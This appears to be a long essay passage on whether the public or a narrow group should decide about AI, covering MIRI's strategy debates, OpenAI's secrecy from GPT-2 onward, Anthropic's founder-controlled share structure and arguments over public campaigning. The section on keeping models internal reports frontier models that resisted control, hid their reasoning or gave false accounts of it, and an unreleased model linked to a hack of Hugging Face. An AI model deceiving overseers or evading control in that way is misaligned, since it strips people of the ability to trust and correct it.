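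His other main argument was that a majoritarian strategy fails if one person or group acting alone can cause a global catastrophe. If 49 of 50 laboratories obey a safety law and the fiftieth builds an AI that can overpower everything else, the obedience of the other 49 makes no difference.

He thought AI was probably like this because he expected sharp jumps in intelligence. The first AI to cross some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, might then decide the outcome for everyone. If the jumps did not happen, he was willing to switch to a majoritarian strategy, and he suggested laws requiring researchers to report their safety plans or penalising those whose AIs did damage.

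The public's limitations play a small part in this, because even a perfectly informed electorate would have needed decades to organise and would still have faced the defector. Yudkowsky wrote that a movement's success depends partly on luck and on "the public's prior willingness to hear". In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) had also warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it", by which he meant people in general, including researchers.

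These arguments are better than an appeal to public ignorance, but they are weaker than they look. A hundred million dollars would have covered two hundred years of the institute's spending, so the local strategy was also far out of reach. A movement that began in 2008 would have had eighteen years to work by now. A careful team can protect people from a careless rival only if it finishes first and its AI can then stop the others. That means trusting a private group with everyone else's future. And if several teams adopt the strategy, each believing it is the careful one, they end up in a race.

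### Arguments about outreach on LessWrong

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (August 2010), Jonah Sinick, then a graduate student in mathematics, complained that the institute was putting people off its own cause. He reported that most of the smart people he had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. He quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he knew of nobody else who could take over his project. Sinick argued that hearing such things made people less willing to think about human extinction at all, so donations to the institute probably did more harm than good.

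Yudkowsky's remark can be reconciled with his phrase "ordinary shmucks", because he claimed an unusual ability to solve the technical problem but no special right to decide what humanity should want. An outsider could accept his claim about values and still ask for evidence of his technical expertise.

Sinick had raised his complaint with Michael Vassar, the institute's president. He understood Vassar to say that anyone put off by such remarks was "too irrational" for their thinking about the subject to be worthwhile. Sinick added that he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to correct him. If he understood correctly, Vassar was showing contempt for clever people who had disliked a boast, not for the general public.

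Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, disagreed with Sinick and thought the institute had done some damage but more good. A month later, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Sinick conceded that his posts had in a sense failed. In 2014 he wrote in a note added to the original post that he had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute and that his criticisms no longer applied to it.

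In late 2013 a LessWrong reader asked in *MIRI strategy* why MIRI had never produced a plain-language pamphlet or video about the danger from AI. The reader had been persuaded by about twenty minutes of conversation and thought a good document could persuade a million people. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, replied that the institute had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He wrote that the "inferential distance" was too great, meaning that a newcomer would have to accept too many unfamiliar steps before the conclusion made sense.

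Muehlhauser guessed that a charity digging wells in Africa might win five useful supporters with 1,000 pamphlets, but that MIRI would need 100,000. He said Yudkowsky's early appeals had attracted people with an "interest in future technology" rather than people "able to think". Yudkowsky had therefore written long essays on reasoning and a Harry Potter novel about a rational Harry, and MIRI was giving the novel out at leading universities and technology companies.

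The phrase "able to think" is unflattering to the people it excludes, but Muehlhauser was talking about recruitment, and an institute that wants a dozen research mathematicians is right to look for them in mathematics departments. His evidence doesn't show whether voters would support a safety law. They could do so without following every step of the argument, just as people can support aviation rules without understanding turbulence. The reader who had asked for a pamphlet also pointed out that one failure was poor evidence about pamphlets in general.

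Others in the discussion had a different objection to mass outreach. One thought MIRI should keep courting an elite audience of scientists, since some senior ones were beginning to listen and could make the subject respectable for junior colleagues. Another, an AI researcher, said that many of the people who might build a dangerous AI remained unconvinced, and that this should worry MIRI more than the views of laymen.

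### Whether elites would cope

Earlier in 2013, in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, Muehlhauser had asked whether people in power would do any better. He observed that otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety and that elites had mishandled the Iraq War, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis. He also gave reasons for hope, taken largely from Shulman. Leaders would probably act if AI gave visible warnings before it became dangerous, as they had about asteroids, and they could find good advisers by simple methods such as looking for Nobel prize winners.

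Muehlhauser was not reassured. He saw a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would arrive without visible warnings, and he noted that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning. In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions.

The economist James Miller feared that even people who understood the danger of superhuman AI might build it, a problem that better education would not solve. He imagined a bettor who learns that the world will end if a certain horse loses. The bettor should stake everything on that horse, because either the bet pays or money stops mattering. Miller thought companies might reason the same way about an AI that was likely to destroy mankind, since nobody would be left to collect on their losses if it did. Two countries that fully understood the danger might also race, each fearing that the other would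 not slow down.

Sinick was more hopeful. He argued that powerful people tend to be the most rational and that even those who do not care about future generations do not want to die. Paul Christiano, who worked on the theory of safe AI, expected that a series of smaller control problems would give researchers practice and give companies a reason to solve them.

If neither the public nor its leaders can cope, anyone arguing for narrow control has to rely on some still smaller group. That autumn Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debated the point with three sympathetic critics: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell; Dario Amodei, a scientist who later co-founded Anthropic; and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

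Yudkowsky began by saying that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", so MIRI's mission was to do it. He ranked dangers by how easily governments could grasp them, with asteroids the easiest, then global warming, engineered viruses and molecular machines. He thought the limit of what governments could understand lay somewhere between the viruses and the machines, and that AI was "just beyond them". Karnofsky strongly disagreed, saying it was not hard to get powerful people to support caution once a technology had military implications. Amodei said that DARPA, the American military research agency, had once declined to fund some synthetic biology work because of the danger.

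Later events partly support Karnofsky and Amodei on this. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged a risk of catastrophic harm from AI, including through loss of control. Governments were evidently able to take up the subject, though signing a declaration does not show that they understood the problem.

Critics also questioned how Yudkowsky compared his own ability with other people's. Yudkowsky complained that people proposed designs for safe AI without asking, as any computer security expert would, how those designs would fail. Karnofsky thought they were careless because they didn't yet take the subject seriously, and that good academics would improve once they did. Amodei objected that all of Yudkowsky's examples of his own unusual skill came from the one field whose standards were in dispute. Steinhardt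 told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge other people's ability by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious.

Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't claiming to be special. He said he had observed that nobody else was doing the work, and that he would gladly change his mind if the National Security Agency turned out to be years ahead of him. This is a fair defence against the charge of arrogance, but it isn't evidence that his judgement was good. Nobody could check his judgement against results, because nobody had built any of the designs. The experiments on expertise give little reason for confidence in anyone's judgement under those conditions.

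They also disagreed about secrecy. Muehlhauser explained that anyone who knew how to make a safe superintelligence would also know much of how to make an unsafe one, so publishing the research might help careless builders. Karnofsky suggested looking at how earlier dangerous technologies had been developed, because he expected people to become serious and cooperative once they recognised a danger. He had already argued that the problem was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky and needed a large, decentralised community of academics. The five argued for hours about professors, presidents and defence agencies, but none of them proposed asking voters.

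### Openness, simple messages and timing

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider audience, examined secrecy in a 2017 paper, "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development". He thought openness would mostly do good in the short term. In the longer term, openness about a developer's safety methods and goals looked beneficial to him, but openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could make a race between developers tighter.

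Suppose the leading company is twelve months ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still be ahead. If it publishes everything and its lead shrinks to two months, it has to skip most of the safety work or lose. The danger comes from competent rivals, so Bostrom's argument would hold however well the public understood AI. He also recognised that openness has the advantage of making it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. OpenAI's founders were discussing the same trade-off in private emails at about that time.

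The economist Robin Hanson, who has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since 2008, relies much more heavily on the ignorance premise. When the White House asked for advice on AI policy in 2025, he told it to do nothing. He then explained that he had proposals he thought would be better than doing nothing, including insurance against robots taking people's jobs and special liability for an AI that suddenly improves itself. He left them out because he believed the public, with so little experience of AI, would take in only the answer to the question "Is there a problem here?" If the answer was yes, he expected elites to fight over the response and do more harm than good.

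Hanson therefore accepts the ignorance and harm premises but rejects the conclusion of the argument from public ignorance, because he does not trust a small group to have control either. He noted that governments do well with sewers and roads, where everyone sees the results, and badly with matters such as nuclear energy. This generalisation is reasonable and fits what psychologists have found about feedback. But his way of giving advice makes the problem worse, because people cannot weigh subtle options that experts keep from them. Oppenheimer made the same complaint about atomic secrets. Hanson was also writing to White House officials, who could have understood a paragraph about insurance.

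Some people thought outreach was merely premature. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, Groff (2017) reported the replies he got when he asked whether AI safety work should include appeals to the public. The prevailing view was that only research was useful for now and that even outreach to elites should wait. People who held this view argued that nobody yet knew how to make an advanced AI safe, so campaigners had little to ask for, and that regulation might restrict careful developers and leave the field to careless ones. They also thought the danger was so far off that working on it resembled "working on climate change in 1900".

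None of these reasons requires a low opinion of the public. Groff mentioned one worry that does involve the harm premise, that members of the public would explain the issue badly and polarise it. He did not accept it, writing that most people can read and learn, and that confrontational campaigns cause more polarisation than friendly ones. He also thought there were already things to ask for, such as coordination between the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons.

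The comparison with 1900 looks poor in hindsight. ChatGPT came out a little over five years later, and governments then had to build expertise and institutions in a hurry. Groff had suggested that preparing some of these early might help. It is less clear whether a public campaign in 2017 would have helped, since campaigners would have had no product to point to and might have ended up with a badly designed law.

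### Criticism from inside the field

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two existential risk researchers, published "Democratising Risk", a critique of their own field. They argued that the field's most influential work mixed the study of human extinction with a moral outlook that puts great weight on a vast and technologically advanced future. Readers could therefore mistake a judgement about which futures are worth having for a technical finding about risk. Few people hold this outlook, and the researchers who do are not representative of humanity. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from the moral outlook, recruit more widely and give the public a say in the policies they recommend.

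They also worried that talk of extinction would encourage governments to take emergency powers. They criticized Bostrom, among others, for writing in 2019 that some future technologies might be so easy to misuse that only extremely thorough surveillance could prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom can reply that he was describing what such technologies might require, not calling for surveillance now, and that he discussed its dangers himself. But a government looking for a justification may ignore that distinction.

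Cremer and Kemp have a strong case about values, for the same reason that Dahl did about nuclear targets. A computer scientist cannot settle whether a small risk to everyone alive is worth taking for the sake of people who may live in a million years. Their case that democracy makes catastrophe less likely is weaker, because the Americans who preferred a nuclear strike on Mashhad to a ground war were an ordinary sample of the public. A defender of the field can also say that nobody needs an unusual moral theory to object to an accident that kills everyone, so the criticism does not undermine the field's central concern.

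Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay "Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies" that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its own power. It raises a great deal of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, and tries to keep some research secret. Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and attributed the pattern to a focus on results, a strong sense of urgency and a habit of working through elites.

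Ngo argued that outsiders cannot see a group's motives. A group that wants control of AI to prevent a disaster will ask for much the same things as one that wants control for its own sake, so other people have good reason to resist both. He expected such resistance and recommended that the AI safety community pay more attention to legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and helping to prevent any group from gaining too much power.

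One reply is that every movement seeks influence, and Ngo granted that nobody gets much done without it. He thought AI safety sought it more than most advocacy groups do, but he offered examples rather than measurements, so the comparison is uncertain. Another reply, which Yudkowsky made in 2008, is that winning broad support takes time the world may not have. That is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't help outsiders tell the two groups apart. Accepting limits that somebody else can enforce would help them do so. By the time Ngo wrote, MIRI itself had turned to campaigning in public.

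## Who decides at the AI companies, from GPT-2 to 2026

The early safety writers argued about machines that nobody had built, but OpenAI, founded in December 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, had to decide what to build, what to publish and whom to consult. Their leaders have justified making these decisions themselves by citing reasons including dangerous users, rivals, slow legislatures and their own fitness for the job, but they have hardly ever said that the public is too ignorant to decide.

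### From a private email to GPT-2

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message to Elon Musk from Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. If AI was inevitable, there was no point in letting the public vote on it, however good the public's judgment. But it is hard to check whether a technology is inevitable, and every company that joins the race for this reason makes it harder to stop.

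On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed colleagues about an essay on whether AI should be open. The essay considered a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" who had enough hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". The site Internal Tech Emails has the text. OpenAI published part of it in 2024, along with Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that he had agreed.

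Sutskever was worried about bad actors, so his argument would hold even if every citizen had a doctorate in computer science. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI had just announced that it would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Lippmann accepted secrecy if leaders were frank about it, but OpenAI's founders were not frank about how long the openness would last.

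OpenAI's founders did not trust each other with sole control either. In 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, warned him against any arrangement in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". They objected even though they knew Musk well and he shared their stated goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the message.

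OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 Charter that its main fiduciary duty was to humanity. A fiduciary, such as the trustee of a child's inheritance, must act in someone else's interest but need not ask that person what to do. OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It also expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. The Charter gave the public no part in these decisions.

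OpenAI first withheld a major model, GPT-2, for safety reasons in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and its largest version had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. OpenAI released the smallest of the four versions but withheld the other three, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It then released the larger versions in May, August and November, and watched for misuse in between.

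In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI and partner institutions reported that some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they saw no sign that anyone had gone beyond discussing it. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did show that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, so the danger was real. Delaying the full release probably prevented very little harm, because two recent Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy of the full model by August, and no wave of abuse followed either release.

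*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading OpenAI to release its systems gradually, so that society could adjust to each one. Altman was right about GPT-2, but the kind of danger OpenAI had in mind did arrive later. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used its model Claude to spy on companies and governments.

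OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because bad actors might misuse it, and it hoped the delay would give others time to discuss the implications. Public ignorance played a small part in the decision, since fake articles work only if readers believe them. OpenAI responded to that problem by telling people to be more sceptical of text they found online.

By 2023 OpenAI was citing competition as well as safety as a reason for secrecy, and it gave no details of GPT-4's size, design or training data. In an interview reposted on downes.ca, Sutskever saw "merit" in the argument that open models help people develop safeguards, because more people would study them. Businesses normally keep secrets from competitors, but a secret kept for profit doesn't protect the public, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is keeping a secret for profit or for safety.

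### "Who elected you?"

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast by CBS on 16 November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026). He said this discomfort was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

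A year later, *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) presented the exchange under a headline about why it was fine that nobody had elected Amodei, though he had not argued this in the exchange. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) collects several reasons he has given elsewhere for waiting to give governments a say. In February 2026 he suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, but said he would not do this now because "the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that he might give up the technology to "the right combination of governments", then spoke only of "some kind of oversight". He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and he thought joint control would take years to arrange.

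Neither of these reasons depends on what voters know. Slow legislatures are a reason to let someone else handle emergencies, but a legislature could debate general rules, such as a constitution for an AI model, in advance. The danger of a single government having control is a good reason to divide control among several governments, but a weaker reason to leave it with a company until those governments agree.

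On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should eventually surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. This would be guardianship by a machine. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency or security. That is hard to reconcile with his answer in February, when he put off a role for elected representatives because they were slow. He could reply that the February remark was only about one company's document and the present day.

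OpenAI makes a similar promise. In *Our principles*, Altman wrote that power over superintelligence could be held by a handful of companies or by people generally, and that OpenAI would work for the second. He wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs", but he didn't say which decisions OpenAI would hand over or to whom. Much of the document is about giving people access to AI rather than a say in it. It also omits OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safer rival. Instead, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to "collaborate" with governments and other developers.

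The companies' leaders are also in a poor position to complain about how little the public knows. In September 2026, Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The filing shows in detail how one of these companies divides up control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of share:

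| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as ordinary shareholders | At most 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company that seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees | Votes on certain protections |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

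The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the F share, so four people can settle almost any question that goes to shareholders. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of public shareholders. The arrangement ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, so two people could have the deciding vote if only three were left. According to figures in the filing, the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but they would still keep the F share's votes.

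However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes the trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, as financially disinterested. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they influence Claude mainly through the directors they pick. That is still a real check, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

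Anthropic's reason for this arrangement comes closer to the argument from public ignorance than anything in the GPT-2 documents. In a draft of the filing that Reuters obtained, the company called its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That claim combines the comparison premise with the trust premise. But the people the arrangement keeps out are investors, who might press for quick profits at the expense of safety. A shareholder vote would not have been democratic either, since shareholders get one vote per share.

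Anthropic's corporate structure may well protect its mission from investors, but it does much less to protect the public from a mistake by the founders or the trustees. The trustees choose their own successors, and the trust agreement is not public (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Dahl's objection to guardians whom the people cannot dismiss applies even if the trustees are as able and honest as they appear.

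### Keeping the strongest models inside

In late 2026 the companies again had to decide whether their models were safe to release, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, but the systems were now far more powerful. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

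The people who favour internal use are mostly afraid of what the models might do, with or without a malicious user. Internal use is an odd remedy for that fear, because a model that its makers can't control is dangerous inside the company too. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

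Keeping advanced models for internal use would also concentrate power more than withholding GPT-2 did. Outsiders copied GPT-2 within six months, and it could do little more than write plausible paragraphs. Anthropic has used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. A company that kept such systems to itself could use them for research, business or politics while everyone else, including legislators, guessed at what they could do. It would also give up the benefit Altman claims for gradual release, that society gets used to each level of AI before the next.

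The case for withholding a dangerous model is good and doesn't depend on contempt for anyone, but the case for letting the company alone decide what happens next is much weaker. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, so even some insiders reject the premise that the company can be trusted. The debate over internal models also leaked to the public, as the atomic energy commissioners had feared would happen with the hydrogen bomb.

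### A race nobody voted for

Garrison Lovely, a journalist and the author of a book on the AI race, thinks the companies talk about democracy without addressing the main question, which is whether to build the technology. He thinks any legitimate process for a technology this important would start there. The companies instead ask people how they would change the product, as when Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on rules for Claude. Lovely writes that no one voted for the race and that no public would. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had been first to build nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say in their use.

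Lovely's best argument is about timing. Amodei has written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027, yet he expects joint oversight by governments to take years. If both predictions are right, elected governments will have a say only after the most important decision has been made. Lovely's claim that Amodei, more than perhaps anyone, has made that decision for everybody else is weaker. Several companies in at least two countries are racing, and the others would probably have carried on without Anthropic. Polls can test whether the public would vote against building such AI, and many find support for slower development.

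The best reply available to Amodei's defenders is that elected governments are free to legislate. A government doesn't need a company's consent to license or ban its models. Legislatures can also act quickly, as Congress did when it put atomic energy under a civilian commission within a year of Hiroshima. But CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to test their products for safety, and it still hadn't a year later. American states have done more, and Rogelberg counts 38 that have adopted transparency or safety measures.

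The companies and their backers also spend money to influence the legislators who would regulate them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* asks how decisions can be democratic in practice under those conditions. Even a company that lobbies for rules may want rules that suit it, as Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) complains. Voters can seek regulation through Congress, but given this spending, Congress's inaction is poor evidence that they agreed to the AI race.

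Another reply is that people choose to use the products. Enormous numbers do, and a ban would take away something many of them value. But about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in 2025, which means many people use Claude because an employer chose it. The artist and researcher Anaïs Daly argues in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026) that people can freely choose among the options on a screen and still have very little influence over who decides what appears there.

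Buying an AI product is also weak evidence that the buyer accepts the risk. An accountant who pays for help with spreadsheets has not agreed to the training of a more dangerous model next year, and a neighbour who refuses to use AI is no safer if that model escapes control. The risk is imposed on the neighbour, and Starr found that people tolerate imposed risks far less than risks they choose. If the companies keep their strongest models for internal use, customers will not be able to reject those models by declining to buy them.

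Inventions do not normally go to a vote, and a majority asked in advance might have rejected many that later proved useful, because people can more easily imagine the dangers of something new than its benefits. This is a good argument against a referendum on every new AI model, but it does not show that inventors should decide alone. Voters don't approve new medicines or reactors either, but a public regulator can refuse to license them, and voters can replace the government that oversees the regulator.

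The comparison with ordinary inventions fits Amodei's views especially poorly. He has written that a competent security official would probably call his imagined "country of geniuses" the most serious national security threat in a century, possibly ever. He can hardly ask for such a product to be treated like the telephone, and he asks for regulation instead.

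## The dispute over whether to campaign for AI safety in public

People who want to restrain the AI companies can play an inside game, by taking jobs at the companies, advising officials and writing policy papers, or an outside game, by pressuring companies and governments through protests, petitions and elections. Until 2023 most people in AI safety played only the inside game, partly because they thought public outreach was premature or too slow.

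In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people followed. The signatories argued that decisions about whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

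No major company paused, but early polls found that most Americans supported a pause. This made it harder to argue that ordinary people would never take the subject seriously, and the proposal gave campaigners something specific to ask for.

The inside game had some successes too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Politicians risk little by repealing a rule that few voters have heard of, which is one of the better arguments for the outside game.

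### Elmore's case for public campaigns

Holly Elmore, who had worked on animal welfare and went on to lead the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, argued for public campaigns in a 2023 essay. She wrote that voters could give legislators a reason to resist the industry's lobbyists. She also worried that safety researchers who depended on AI companies for a salary or access to models would become too friendly to them. She wanted an indefinite worldwide pause, with companies required to prove their systems were safe before resuming.

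Elmore answered several objections that she had heard from colleagues or expected to hear:

| Objection | Elmore's answer |
|---|---|
| Protesters will embarrass the people working quietly with companies and officials. | In animal welfare, radical groups make moderate ones look reasonable, and companies become readier to deal with the moderates. |
| "Pause AI" is too vague to be a policy. | Campaigners show what people want, and legislators work out the details. |
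| Campaigning will turn AI into a party issue. | AI will become one anyway, and a broad coalition makes it harder to attach to one party. |
| A pause would do more good later, just before AI becomes dangerous. | Nobody knows where that point is, and winning support takes time. |
| If a pause limits computing power while algorithms improve, AI could leap ahead when the limit ends. | Governments could raise the limit in small, planned steps. |

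These objections concern the reactions of companies, the way parties compete and the technical effects of a pause, and none of them depends on the public being ignorant. Elmore's answer about parties is the weakest, because a campaign could still make AI a party issue sooner, or a more bitter one. She herself imagined Trump adopting the words "Pause AI" and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. One of her examples of successful campaigning was the American prohibition of alcohol, which the country repealed after thirteen years, so it also shows that campaigners can win a bad law.

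That autumn, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had gone to a protest with a sign that read "Careful Now", because he could not think of anything else he fully believed that would fit on a sign. He said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse. Elmore replied that people who see the words "Pause AI" take away the broader message that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option.

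Elmore also said she was not very concerned if people came away with a picture of AI biased toward danger, since she had little room and put the warning first. Every campaigner has to leave things out, but a movement that accepts a biased picture gives its opponents a fair reason to call its supporters misinformed.

By the end of that exchange, Miles thought a pause would be better than no pause, but he still doubted that campaigning for one would improve the world. He found politics so chaotic, with so little feedback, that he could hardly tell whether an action would help or hurt. That is a good reason for modesty, but it applies equally to advising a senator in private.

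### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025 the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good. He thought AI safety already had real public support and that organisers were about to spoil it.

His main argument was that useful demands keep changing. If a movement had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, as the 2023 letter proposed, its demand would have been unworkable two years later. A small group of specialists can drop an outdated demand quickly, but members of a mass movement may see dropping it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling.

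Leicht warned that some apparent victories could even be counterproductive, such as companies keeping advanced models for internal use. A year later, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating that approach. People who had protested against the release of dangerous models might have been satisfied with it, even though the companies would still be using the models.

Leicht said that a popular movement could not match the technical awareness of a narrow elite one, which is a mild form of the ignorance premise. But most of this argument would also apply to a movement of 100,000 engineers, because they too would struggle to change their slogan every six months. Campaigners can partly avoid this problem by choosing a demand that new models don't make outdated, such as "until it is safe", though this leaves open who decides what is safe.

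He also expected the movement to lose control of its message. To attract enough people, organisers would have to appeal to worries about jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those worries might then dominate the campaign. This claim is about people's priorities rather than their knowledge. A nurse who joins because she fears for her job can care less about superintelligence than the organisers do without having misunderstood anything.

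Leicht's complaint about simplification comes closer to the argument from public ignorance. He thought a movement would need very simple claims and could not form around clever policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist working in AI safety, went further. He told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" with a bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation, and gave the water use of data centres as an example. His argument combines the ignorance premise with the harm premise, and it needs evidence about what people in these groups believe and what laws they would get passed.

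In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thought public opposition had influenced senators because they believed it was spontaneous. Leicht objects that if rich donors pay to start a movement, politicians may dismiss everyone who agrees with it, including people who would have agreed anyway.

He also feared that extreme protesters would discredit careful researchers. He accepted Elmore's argument that radicals can help moderates, but only if onlookers can clearly tell them apart. In AI safety, the same donors might be funding both. This is a good answer to her comparison with animal welfare. He expected politicians and journalists, as well as voters, to confuse the two groups.

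Cathy Rogers, who studies protest movements at the British research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that some people in the field were "very rude and dismissive, frankly, about public involvement". She thought others had a slightly more reasonable worry, that AI would become polarised. Dan Kahan's surveys on climate change support that worry but not the contempt, since the people who knew the most science disagreed with one another the most.

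Instead of a movement, Leicht wanted narrow groups, such as artists working on copyright or young people campaigning for child safety. This would give people a say in the parts of the subject that affect them most directly. But in a 2026 interview with Transformer, he was wary of explaining extinction risk to the "lowest common denominator", though he admitted he had no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called this attitude a sort of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress would act on AI regardless, and that the groups that had organised to take part would shape the law. If McCoy is right, staying out of public politics would not keep the issue simple or prevent its capture by particular interests, because the industry and other campaigners would be involved anyway.

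### From research institutes to street protests

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders made the change because they had concluded that research was very unlikely to make superintelligent AI safe in time, not because they had gained faith in voters. They wanted governments to stop the technology's development. Yudkowsky had once hoped that a single capable team could make it safe, but he no longer believed that any team could.

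Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book, written for general readers, called for an international ban and became a bestseller. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco.

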